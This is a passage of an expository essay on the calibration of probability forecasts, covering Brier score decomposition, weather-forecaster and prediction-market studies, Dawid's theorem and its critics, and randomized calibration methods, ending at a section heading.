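This is the same algebra that proves the Brier rule proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. The term (q − f)² is the group's calibration error. The rest, f(1 − f), would remain even if the forecaster had chosen the best possible number for the group. Averaged over all the groups, it equals F(1 − F) minus the average of (f − F)², where F is the frequency over the whole record. So

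Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution is the average of (f − F)² and measures how well the forecaster separated days with different frequencies of rain. Uncertainty is F(1 − F), which depends only on the weather. Meteorologists usually call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a smaller value means better calibration.

Dan sorts the days exactly as Clara does, but says 0 where she says 0.1 and 0.7 where she says 0.5.

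| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Clara | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Dan | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.195 |

Dan is badly calibrated but still scores better than Ben. Dan's forecasts are also easier to correct. Anyone with a long enough record of them can learn to read his 0 as 0.1 and his 0.7 as 0.5, and will then do as well as Clara. Ben's forecasts can't be improved this way, because he gives the same probability every day.

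Brier scores from different places are hard to compare because they depend so much on the local weather. In a desert town where it rains one day in fifty, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.02 every day gets a score of 0.0196, far better than Clara's, without knowing anything about particular days. Winkler and Murphy found a mild version of this in St. Louis. Five gauges there had their own forecasts, and the forecasts for the gauge that recorded rain least often had the best scores.

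The split also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If each forecast is in its own group, every f is 0 or 1, so even an ignorant forecaster gets the highest possible resolution, and the whole Brier score counts as calibration error. The parts are meaningful only when the groups are large enough for their frequencies to be informative.

### What calibration is good for

Even a forecaster as uninformed as Ben can be calibrated, so it may not be obvious why calibration matters. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration on a finite set of events is what makes probabilities useful for decisions. He calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen. The predictions don't have to be equal, and the definition doesn't involve a long run or a true chance.

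This condition is very weak if it is applied only to the whole record. On the same 100 days, someone who gave rain a probability of 1 on thirty of the dry days and 0 on the other 70 days would satisfy it. Höltgen therefore requires calibration on each set of events that matter equally to the person using the forecasts.

His example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day gives a loss of 1, getting wet without it gives a loss of 3, and the other two combinations give no loss. If p is the probability of rain, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 0.25. The total loss on the days with the umbrella depends only on how many of them are dry. If the forecasts give the right number of wet days both for the days with the umbrella and for the days without it, the total expected loss must equal the total actual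 loss.

Someone who relies on Ben's forecasts carries the umbrella every day, expects to pay a total of 70, and pays 70. Someone who relies on Clara's leaves it at home when the forecast is 0.1 and carries it when the forecast is 0.5, expects to pay 15 + 25 = 40, and pays 40. Dan's forecasts lead to the same decisions as Clara's and the same cost of 40, but someone who relies on them expects to pay only 15.

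In this case Dan's poor calibration only makes the budget wrong. It would also lead to worse decisions for someone for whom getting wet costs two-thirds as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. That person takes an umbrella only when the probability of rain is above 0.6, so they would carry one on the 50 days when Dan says 0.7. This would cost them 25, whereas leaving it at home would have cost about 17. Höltgen shows that when forecasts are calibrated at every stated value, the threshold that minimises a person's expected cost also gives the lowest actual cost of any threshold. This holds for everyone whose costs stay the same from day to day, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what those costs are.

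But the stakes of a decision can change from day to day. Someone who minds rain much more on Saturdays needs forecasts that are calibrated on Saturdays, and calibration over the whole week doesn't guarantee that. Höltgen acknowledges that the condition becomes stricter as the range of choices grows. The forecasts would have to be perfect to guarantee a correct comparison of every possible sequence of decisions over 100 days.

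He also answers Perdomo and Recht, who argued in 2025 that calibration helps people interpret forecasts in the same way but otherwise "doesn't mean much". He replies that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one who is equally good at telling cases apart, and that calibration lets people foresee how a policy will turn out for them. The comparison of Clara with Dan supports both points. Ben's forecasts give some support to Perdomo and Recht, because a person who relies on Ben gets an accurate estimate of a cost that is higher than it needs to be.

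A record covers only days whose weather is already known, so using it for future decisions means assuming that the forecaster will stay calibrated. Höltgen offers a counting argument for this assumption. Suppose the average error over a large collection of forecasts is 0.2. At most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 forecasts from that collection have an average error below 0.05, and fewer than one in 200 of the possible samples of 500 do. A good record is therefore unlikely to come from a bad collection, if the record is like a fair sample. But a winter's forecasts may not be a fair sample of a year that includes summer thunderstorms.

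### Weather forecasters in the 1970s

In the St. Louis experiment, which ran from November 1972 to March 1973, fourteen forecasters on ordinary duty gave separate probabilities of rain at five gauges. The average forecast for a gauge differed from the frequency of rain there by about 0.01. This agreement is weak evidence, because Ben's forecasts would show it too, but the reliability diagram was also good. The forecasters were slightly too cautious, with low probabilities a little too high and high ones a little too low.

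The same people did much worse when asked for the probability of rain at one or more of the twenty gauges. Their average forecast was 0.240, but the observed frequency was 0.332. In 59 of the 771 sets they gave the whole area a lower probability than one of the gauges in it, which is incoherent, since rain at the gauge is rain in the area. In another 689 sets they gave the area the same probability as the gauge with the highest probability, which would be right only if rain anywhere in the area was certain to reach that gauge too. It seems the forecasters knew the weather well enough but hardly distinguished this question from the one they answered every day.

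At about the same time, Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested the temperature forecasts of four experienced forecasters in Denver. They asked two of the forecasters to name a temperature that the day's high or low was as likely to be above as below. The forecasters then split the range on each side of that temperature into two equally likely parts, and split the outer part again in the same way. These judgements gave a 50 percent interval and a wider 75 percent interval. Out of 132 forecasts, the temperature fell within the narrower interval 60 times (45 percent) and within the wider one 97 times (73 percent). The expected numbers were 66 and 99, and chance could easily account for the differences.

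The other two forecasters gave probabilities for intervals of fixed width, 5 and 9 degrees Fahrenheit, and were overconfident. Over 122 forecasts, their average probabilities were 0.60 and 0.80, but the temperature fell inside the intervals with frequencies of only 0.46 and 0.66. If the forecasts were independent, gaps that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It might be easier to choose an interval for a given probability than a probability for a given interval. But different people used the two methods, and one of the forecasters who used fixed intervals set the middle temperature 1.5 degrees too low on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the forecaster.

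The Denver forecasters also did better than they would have by predicting the month's typical temperature every day. Their middle temperatures were off by 3.8 degrees on average, compared with 8.9 degrees for the month's typical temperature over the previous five years. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed American programmes of this kind and concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

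### Prediction markets

Much larger records now come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025.

Le fitted a curve that relates the odds implied by a price to the odds that the event happened. Its main number is a slope. If the curve has no general tilt towards yes or no, a slope of 1 means perfect calibration. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi, by the time left before the contract closed:

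| Subject | Under 1 hour | 24–48 hours | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

With a slope of 1.83 and no tilt, a price of 70 cents on a political contract corresponds to a frequency of about 83 percent. In the last hour of a weather contract, the same price corresponds to about 64 percent. A check that did not assume this form of curve gave similar results, with estimated frequencies at 75 cents of 89 percent for politics and 69 percent for weather. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents.

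Political contracts had the worst calibration of the six subjects on Kalshi but the best Brier score, 0.119, against 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. Their calibration error, 0.024, was far higher than the others', but so was their resolution, 0.147. Like Dan's forecasts, their prices separated likely events from unlikely ones very well but needed correcting before they could be read as probabilities.

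The number of trades makes these results look more precise than they are. Thousands of people may trade on one election, but it has only one result. When Le treated the trades on each event as a cluster, the margins of error for the slopes became about 50 times larger, as wide as they would be with 1/2,500 as many trades that were all independent. About half of the variation between slopes was then noise, although politics still stood out.

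Pooling hides some errors here as well. Between one and three hours before closing, the pooled slope for political contracts was 0.93, which looks close to perfect. But the slope was 1.81 for contracts on the Electoral College and −0.14 for a small group on the Biden administration, so in that small group higher prices went with lower frequencies.

### Whose probability is a market price?

A contract on an exchange looks just like de Finetti's betting ticket, but de Finetti asked one person for a single price at which they would either buy or sell. A trade on an exchange needs one person willing to buy at a price and another willing to sell at it. If both are trading on their opinions, the buyer usually thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and the seller thinks it is less likely.

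The price need not even equal the traders' average belief, as Charles Manski showed in a 2006 paper that Le cites. Suppose that ten traders have 60 dollars each, and that each spends it all on whichever side seems underpriced. Six believe in the event to degree 0.9 and four to degree 0.5. At a price of 60 cents, the six spend 360 dollars on 600 contracts that pay if the event happens. The four spend 240 dollars on 600 contracts that pay if it doesn't, at 40 cents each. The two sides match, so the market settles at 60 cents, although the average belief is 0.74 and no trader believes in the event to degree 0.6.

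If such events also happened with a frequency of 0.74, the price would be too close to 50 cents, as political prices tend to be. Le suggests that strong disagreement between traders may explain the political results, but the data can't separate this from other explanations, such as attitudes to risk.

The price also depends on how much money each trader puts in. On Kalshi, trades of more than 10,000 contracts made up 0.15 percent of all trades but about 15 percent of the volume. In political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so prices in the large trades were further from the frequencies. The same pattern on Polymarket was too uncertain to rely on. Some traders may also be buying insurance, like the club owner who bets on the other team, in which case their trades are a poor guide even to their own opinions.

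A calibrated market therefore doesn't show that any of its traders is calibrated. In the example with ten traders, if such events happened 60 percent of the time, the price would be right, but six traders would be far too confident and the other four too doubtful. We would need a trader's own forecasts to check that trader's beliefs, but Le's data don't identify who made each trade.

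## Why consistent forecasters expect to pass the frequency test

A coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The rules of probability require this certainty however badly the forecasts have done so far.

Philip Dawid proved this in 1982. He told Vovk and Shafer (2023), in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, that the work grew out of twice-yearly meetings between London statisticians and doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. The doctors wanted to use statistics in clinical decisions. Discussions of probabilistic predictions led Dawid to ask when such numbers have any relation to what people want to know.

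### Above or below the median

In an unpublished 1962 paper, John Pratt of Harvard worked out a simpler case that contains most of the difficulty. Every evening a forecaster names a median for the next day's highest temperature in Denver, a figure the forecaster thinks the temperature is as likely to be above as below. Suppose the temperature then exceeds that day's median on 80 of the first 100 days.

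A person might give medians for 100 factual quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury (both examples from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*), without learning any of the answers until the end. If this person regards the answers as independent, the number that fall above their medians should behave like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so the probability of 80 or more is below one in a billion. J. M. Harrison, in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977), attributed this extreme result to the assumption of independence. All the medians come from one person, who may tend to guess low, and Harrison argued that someone unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent.

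A person who gives medians for a set of questions can coherently expect to be miscalibrated. Suppose they think that either 80 percent or 20 percent of the answers will be above their medians, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. For any single question, the probability of an answer above the median is then 1/2, so each median matches their beliefs, but they are certain that the final share will be far from one half. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows more generally that, without feedback, a person expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events if and only if they regard the events as independent.

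Feedback can change the person's median for the second answer. If they learn that the first answer was above the median they gave for it, their probability that they tend to guess low rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that the second answer exceeds the median they were about to give is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 rather than 0.5, so they have to name a higher one.

The Denver forecaster makes this kind of correction every evening. Each median is based on all earlier temperatures, so the probability of exceeding it is 1/2 whatever has happened before. Every three-day pattern, such as "above, above, below", therefore has probability 1/8. For this forecaster the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, even though temperatures on successive days are closely related.

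Even after 80 out of 100 results have come in above their medians, the forecaster still gives probability 1/2 to the next result being above its median, and still thinks it almost impossible that 80 or more of the next hundred will be. They may have learned from the results by raising their medians a good deal along the way. But they can't coherently think the medians are probably still too low, since a figure they think is probably too low isn't their median.

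### Dawid's theorem

Dawid extended this from medians to forecasts of any size. The forecaster starts with one coherent probability distribution, Π, over everything they might observe. Each day's forecast is the probability of the next day's event under Π, given everything the forecaster knows by then, including all earlier results. Each evening, a checker uses a selection rule to decide whether the next day will count. The rule may depend on anything the forecaster knows, including the forecast itself.

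After k days, let ν_k be the number of selected days, p_k the share of them on which the event happened, and π_k the average forecast for them. The theorem is:

With Π-probability 1, if ν_k → ∞, then p_k − π_k → 0.

The forecaster is certain that if the rule keeps selecting days forever, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain will shrink to zero. The rule can't use a day's outcome to decide whether to select that day, because a checker who could pick out the dry days afterwards would always find a frequency of zero. The theorem doesn't require the days to be independent or alike, or assume that rain has a true probability.

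A rule might select the days on which the forecast is between 0.69 and 0.71. The forecaster must then be certain that the frequency of rain on those days will end up in or arbitrarily close to that range. A reliability diagram checks whether it does. Other rules can reveal errors that a reliability diagram misses. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and a forecaster keeps giving heads a probability of one half. Selecting only the tosses that follow tails exposes the error, because all of them land heads.

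No forecaster could hope to pass every conceivable rule. Whatever the weather turns out to be, some list of dates will contain only dry days, and a rule that selects those dates uses no forbidden information. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, therefore considers only rules that a computer program could carry out. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and if each event in such a numbered list has probability 1, so does the event that they all happen. So a forecaster who is certain of passing each computable rule must also be certain of passing all of them together.

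### Why the gap has to shrink

The proof uses the forecast error on each selected day, which is 1 minus the forecast if the event happens and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 gives an error of +0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, so the expected error is zero. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecast has an error variance above 0.25.

The forecaster has already taken earlier results into account, so they give no reason to expect a positive or a negative error. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. The average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n), so for 10,000 selected days the standard deviation is at most 0.005. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is then at most one in a hundred.

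That makes a large gap unlikely at any one late stage, but the theorem says that the gap eventually becomes small and stays small. To prove this, Dawid divides the first selected error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, and adds up the results. The variance of this running total never exceeds

¼ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.41.

A running total is a martingale if the expected value of its next step is always zero. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If it kept swinging between two levels instead, a gambler could make an unlimited profit by buying whenever it fell to the lower level and selling whenever it reached the upper one. Because each step has an expected gain of zero, unlimited losses elsewhere would have to balance that profit, and the bound on the variance rules them out.

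If the weighted total of the errors settles to a finite limit, their ordinary average must go to zero. If the average error stayed near 0.1, the weighted total would grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which increases without bound. Kronecker's lemma, a standard result, also covers averages that fluctuate.

### A certainty that seems unreasonable

Poor calibration is common, even among experienced forecasters like the two in Denver who were overconfident about their temperature intervals. Dawid remarks that no realistic forecaster would be too sure of being calibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must be certain of it.

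Dawid thought that giving miscalibration probability zero conflicted with a principle most people find attractive, which forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish church to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Dawid allowed exceptions for events that a person can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exactly specified point on a board. Miscalibration can't be safely ignored, and he wrote that the result had shaken his confidence that coherence applies everywhere.

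Dawid concludes that it is incoherent to recalibrate sequential forecasts, that is, to adjust them to correct for a bad record. Suppose events given 30 percent have happened only 20 percent of the time, and the forecaster resolves to say 20 percent whenever they feel inclined to say 30. They already knew the record when they arrived at 30 percent, so if that was their probability given all they knew, 20 percent can't be their probability given the same information. Someone who holds both will buy a ticket on rain for 0.30 and sell it for 0.20, losing 0.10 whether or not it rains.

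Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, reach a similar conclusion without using the order of the forecasts. Let f be a correction that depends only on the number, so that every probability p becomes f(p). If ten mutually exclusive events cover all the possibilities and have probability 0.1 each, their corrected probabilities must also add up to 1 to be coherent, so f(0.1) is 0.1. Any seven of these events together have probability 0.7, and the corrected value must equal the sum of the seven corrected probabilities, so f(0.7) is 0.7. The same argument applies to every fraction, so a correction of this kind that keeps coherent probabilities coherent must leave them unchanged.

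The argument still allows corrections that depend on the event. A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain may change 80 percent for rain to 70 and 20 percent for no rain to 30. But the forecaster can't raise every 20 percent to 30, because five temperature ranges with a 20 percent probability each would then add up to 150 percent. Kadane and Fischhoff infer that if a person's numbers need a general correction, they were never probabilities, only answers on a scale that looks like probability. They also doubt that such corrections are reliable in practice. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction learned from one set can make answers to the other worse.

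A listener who knows Dan's record can still treat his 0.7 as evidence and read it as 0.5. Dan can't do the same, because his 0.7 is supposed to be the conclusion he drew from all the evidence.

### Holding a distribution tentatively

Dawid responded by giving up some coherence. He compared a person's distribution to a computer system for medical diagnosis. Doctors use the system while it seems to work, and change or replace it when its probabilities clearly don't match what happens to patients. This causes no embarrassment, because nobody thought the system infallible. Dawid argued that people must treat their own distributions in the same way. If an event picked out in advance happens after the distribution gave it a probability near zero, the whole distribution is in doubt. He admitted that revising it is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

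Dawid is applying Cournot's principle here, although he agrees with de Finetti that probabilities are beliefs. When Vovk and Shafer pointed this out, Dawid replied that most Bayesians, the statisticians who revise degrees of belief in light of data, would not recognise the principle, and that he was "a very untypical Bayesian". In 2004 he had stated the test in a stricter form, in which a theory fails only if it gives probability exactly 1 to an event named in advance and the event does not occur. Testing calibration in this form would usually take infinitely many observations. He later called it "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant probability one. But *On Individual Risk* (2014) still treats a failure of overall calibration as discrediting the whole distribution.

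The practical version of the test is convenient because the checker needs to know only the forecasts, and nothing else about Π. Every coherent forecaster, however unusual their beliefs, assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to 80 out of 100 temperatures falling above the median. If this happens, the forecaster may have been very unlucky, may have judged the weather badly, or may have announced numbers that didn't come from one coherent distribution. The checker can't tell which from the record alone.

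Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but not the conclusion Dawid drew from it. To write down Π, a person would have to list everything they might learn each day in the future, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet, and decide in advance how each would affect their forecasts. They would also need a perfect memory. Kadane thought this was beyond human capability. If somebody did have such a distribution, he didn't find their certainty of being calibrated in the long run unreasonable. It means believing that, in the infinitely distant future, they will know everything about tomorrow's rain except what is irreducibly random. He also asked which finite record should lead this person to conclude that they were miscalibrated, since no finite record constrains the long-run frequency and the person has already decided how to respond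 to each one.

The remark about limits is correct, but it doesn't answer Pratt's case, where a finite record has a definite and tiny probability. Kadane's doubt that anyone could state Π is harder to answer, though it seems to support Dawid's argument as much as it weakens it. A real forecaster has worked out only part of an opinion, and when something happens that this part doesn't cover, the forecaster has to revise the opinion without an earlier plan to follow.

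Teddy Seidenfeld argued instead, in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), that if every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 every day and someone who gives it 0.2 are equally certain of passing the frequency test. This argument is convincing about choosing an opinion beforehand, but less convincing once there is a record. If 200 of 1,000 days turn out wet, the first forecaster can still say that the long-run frequency will be 0.7, but few people would go on using the forecasts.

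Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that if the long-run test includes enough selection rules, any two sequences of forecasts that pass it on the same weather must come to agree. Suppose one forecast exceeds the other by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. If the test selects only those days, the two average forecasts always differ by at least 0.1, so the frequency can't approach both. Ben, who said 0.3 every day, would fail on the days when Clara said 0.1, if the checker may use Clara's information. Dawid suggests that the values on which successful forecasters agree could count as objective probabilities, relative to the information they use. But no computable procedure can find these values for every sequence of weather, and for some sequences no computable forecasts pass the test.

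Frank Lad's *The calibration question* (1984) rejects limiting frequency as irrelevant to the probability of any event, and redefines calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion. Under this definition, every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. The desert forecaster who says 70 percent every morning is then well calibrated, and we need another word for what is wrong with the forecasts. Lad still thought a bad record meant something. He wrote that a person may put some bad experiences down to "luck", but must weigh this against a sense of how inadequate their own knowledge was. That is close to the judgement Dawid wanted forecasters to make, although Lad's abstract gives no rule for making it.

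### Weather that defeats the forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful but not impossible that some coherent distribution could adjust for its past errors well enough to stay calibrated whatever the weather. Such a distribution would remove the conflict.

David Oakes's one-page paper *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* shows that no forecasting distribution is calibrated for every random process. For any such distribution, it constructs a process in which the true chance of rain always differs from the forecast. If the forecast x is 0.5 or less, the true chance is x + 0.5. If x is above 0.5, the true chance is 1 − x. A forecast of 0.3 therefore comes with a true chance of 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 with a true chance of 0.3. If the forecaster says 0.3 on infinitely many days, it will almost certainly rain on about 80 percent of them.

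An even simpler version involves no chance. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot (2013) imagines an adversary who makes it snow whenever the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5 and keeps the day dry otherwise. Snow then falls on every day with a low forecast and on none with a high one. At least one of these groups of days is infinite, and in that group the average forecast always differs from the frequency of snow by at least 0.5.

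Suppose the forecaster uses the rule of succession, (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r snowy days in n. The first six days go as follows:

| Day | Forecast of snow | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Dry |
| 2 | 0.333 | Snow |
| 3 | 0.500 | Dry |
| 4 | 0.400 | Snow |
| 5 | 0.500 | Dry |
| 6 | 0.429 | Snow |

The adversary has produced strict alternation, which this rule never detects. The overall record looks fine, but it never snows when the forecast is 0.5 and always snows when it is lower.

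The troublesome sequence can occur even if the weather doesn't respond to forecasts. Because the forecasting method is fixed, anyone who knows it can work out the whole sequence before the first day. In this example, it is dry, snow, dry, snow, and so on. A forecaster who gave some probability to alternation from the start would do well on this sequence but badly on another. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing their probabilities partly at random, as Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998).

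Oakes's result does not contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gives almost no probability to the sequences on which they would fail the test. Under the opinion behind the rule of succession, strict alternation over the first twenty days has a probability of about one in four million, and alternation for ever has probability zero. This is reassuring only to the extent that we trust the opinion, which the test was supposed to examine.

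### How common failure is

Mark Schervish, commenting on Oakes in 1985, showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences, more than could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary who sets the weather to defeat the forecaster can ignore the forecasts on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and let each of those days be either snowy or dry. These days become too rare to make the forecaster calibrated, but every way of filling them gives a different sequence. Schervish also proved that there are sequences on which every computable system fails. As Belot quotes him, he concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability".

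Dawid replied that an uncountable set can still be very sparse. Every computable coherent forecaster gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which all computable systems fail. Schervish doubted that calibration mattered much. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, he says that the purpose of probabilistic induction is to learn what we can from the past and adjust our uncertainty about what comes next, not to eventually know what nature will do. He found it unclear what role calibration had in this.

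Belot strengthened Schervish's result using a standard of size from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits. The standard can be described equivalently as a game in which two players build an endless weather record by taking turns adding blocks of days of any length. The first player wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the second wants to prevent this. If the second player can always win, mathematicians call the set of calibrated sequences "meagre" and treat its members as rare.

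The second player wins by copying the adversary on every turn. Suppose the first 1,000 days have gone as well as possible for the first player. After at most about 3,000 days of adversarial weather, the average error will be at least 0.25 on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones. The first player can then bring the error back down, but the second raises it again on the next turn. Large errors therefore return infinitely often, and the gap never settles at zero. By this standard, every forecasting system fails on typical sequences, and a typical sequence makes every computable system fail. Belot draws the uncomfortable conclusion that anyone who thinks rationality requires coherence must be certain of succeeding at a task while knowing that failure is typical among the possibilities.

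How much this should worry us depends on whether we should expect a sequence to be "typical" in this sense. By the same game, the coin-toss sequences in which the proportion of heads tends to one half are also meagre, because the second player can keep adding long runs of heads. A typical sequence therefore has no limiting frequency. Hardly anyone doubts for that reason that a fair coin will come up heads about half the time, so we need not expect a sequence to fall outside a set just because the set is meagre. Still, calling the bad sequences improbable relies on somebody's distribution, and Belot can fairly ask why the forecaster's own distribution should settle the matter.

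Francesca Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that many replies to Belot's wider argument change the theory of coherent belief substantially. Simon Huttegger would avoid distinctions that only infinitely many observations could reveal, and Brian Weatherson would let people have imprecise probabilities. Adam Elga suggests dropping countable additivity, which de Finetti never accepted, as do Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. Without it, a coherent forecaster need not be certain about what happens in an endless series, but must still be confident about finite records. For example, a forecaster who learns each evening only whether it rained must be at least 99 percent sure that over the next 10,000 days the average forecast will be within 0.05 of the frequency of rain.

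## How a forecaster without knowledge can pass

An adversary can defeat any fixed method of forecasting, but Foster and Vohra avoided this problem in *Asymptotic Calibration* by letting the forecaster randomize. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, states their theorem for a forecaster who divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and announces only their midpoints, which are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 when m is 10. The forecaster can choose among these values, partly at random, and be almost sure of passing whatever the sequence of wet and dry days. To pass, the forecaster needs the frequency of rain on the days when a value is announced to end up within 1/(2m) of that value, or within 0.05 when there are ten intervals. This applies to every value announced on more than a vanishing share of days.

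Under Dawid's theorem, forecasters are also certain of being calibrated, but that certainty is part of their own opinion about the weather. In Foster and Vohra's theorem, the only probabilities are those of the lots the forecaster draws, so the forecaster needs no opinion about the weather. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report.

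### Repairing the record

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. The forecaster may announce a chance of rain of 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running error, which is the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast minus the forecast itself. A value not yet used has an error of zero.

Each evening the forecaster announces a value whose error is zero, if there is one. If there isn't, it must have rained at least once after a forecast of 0, so the error at 0 is positive. By the same reasoning, the error at 1 is negative. Somewhere from 0 to 1, then, are two neighbouring values where the error changes from positive to negative. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, favouring the one with the smaller error. If one error is twice as large as the other, the value with the smaller error is twice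 as likely to be picked.

Here are six days with only three permitted forecasts, 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Day | Error at 0 | Error at 0.5 | Error at 1 | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | untried | 0 | Wet |
| 2 | +1 | untried | untried | 0.5 | Dry |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | untried | 1 | Dry |
| 4 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 (chance 1/3) or 0.5 (chance 2/3); the lot gives 0.5 | Wet |
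| 5 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | Wet |
| 6 | +1 | +0.17 | −1 | 0.5 (chance 6/7) or 1 (chance 1/7); the lot gives 0.5 | Dry |

After day 6, two of the four days forecast at 0.5 have been wet, so the error for that forecast is zero again and the forecaster says 0.5 on day 7.

Multiplying the old error at the announced value by the new day's error shows why this works. The product is positive when the new error adds to the old one and negative when it offsets it. If day 4 is wet, the product is 1 × 1 with probability 1/3 and −0.5 × 0.5 with probability 2/3, which averages 1/6. If day 4 is dry, the product is 1 × 0 with probability 1/3 and −0.5 × −0.5 with probability 2/3, which also averages 1/6. An adversary therefore cannot raise the average by choosing the weather. The average is proportional to the distance between the two neighbouring forecasts, so a finer scale makes it smaller. The old errors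 are running averages, so each new day also dilutes them, and this dilution outweighs the added error whenever the old errors are large compared with that distance.

Foster and Hart prove that if forecasts are multiples of 1/N, the method's long-run average error is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 for multiples of 0.1. No method limited to those values could guarantee a smaller error, because if it rains at random on one day in twenty, forecasts of 0 and 0.1 are both wrong by 0.05. They call the method "backcasting" because the forecaster predicts nothing and only tries to correct errors in the past record.

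The lot has to stay secret until the weather is settled. An adversary who saw it on day 4 could make it rain after a 0 and keep it dry after a 0.5, which would raise the average product from 1/6 to 1/2. But this weakness depends on the checker counting days with a forecast of 69.9 percent separately from days with 70 percent. If the checker lets each forecast count partly towards nearby values, with weights that change smoothly, Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can pass without drawing lots, even against an adversary who hears each forecast first. For example, if the adversary makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 0.5, the forecaster can announce numbers that approach 0.5 from both sides. It snows after the slightly lower ones and stays dry after the slightly higher ones, so a checker who pools them finds snow on about half the days.

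### Why such a method has to exist

In 1995, Hart found a short proof that some method of this kind must exist, though the proof doesn't show how to construct it. He treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather each day, possibly at random, and who remembers all earlier forecasts. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster chooses from a fixed list of forecasts.

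Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each evening and round it to the nearest of 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.05. Over T days with N permitted forecasts, luck adds an average error of at most ½√(N/T), which is 0.05 for ten forecasts and 1,000 days. The expected error is therefore at most 0.1. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected error of at most 1/N.

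So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a good reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that the forecaster has a single strategy that is good against every rainmaker. Hart points out that this kind of inference is usually a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that all children have the same mother. The inference is valid here because each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random.

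This proof uses only one fact about calibration, which is that a forecaster who knows the probabilities will probably pass. Any sensible test has that property, because a checker doesn't want to fail someone who is right. Being fair to experts in this way seems to let people who know nothing pass too.

### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

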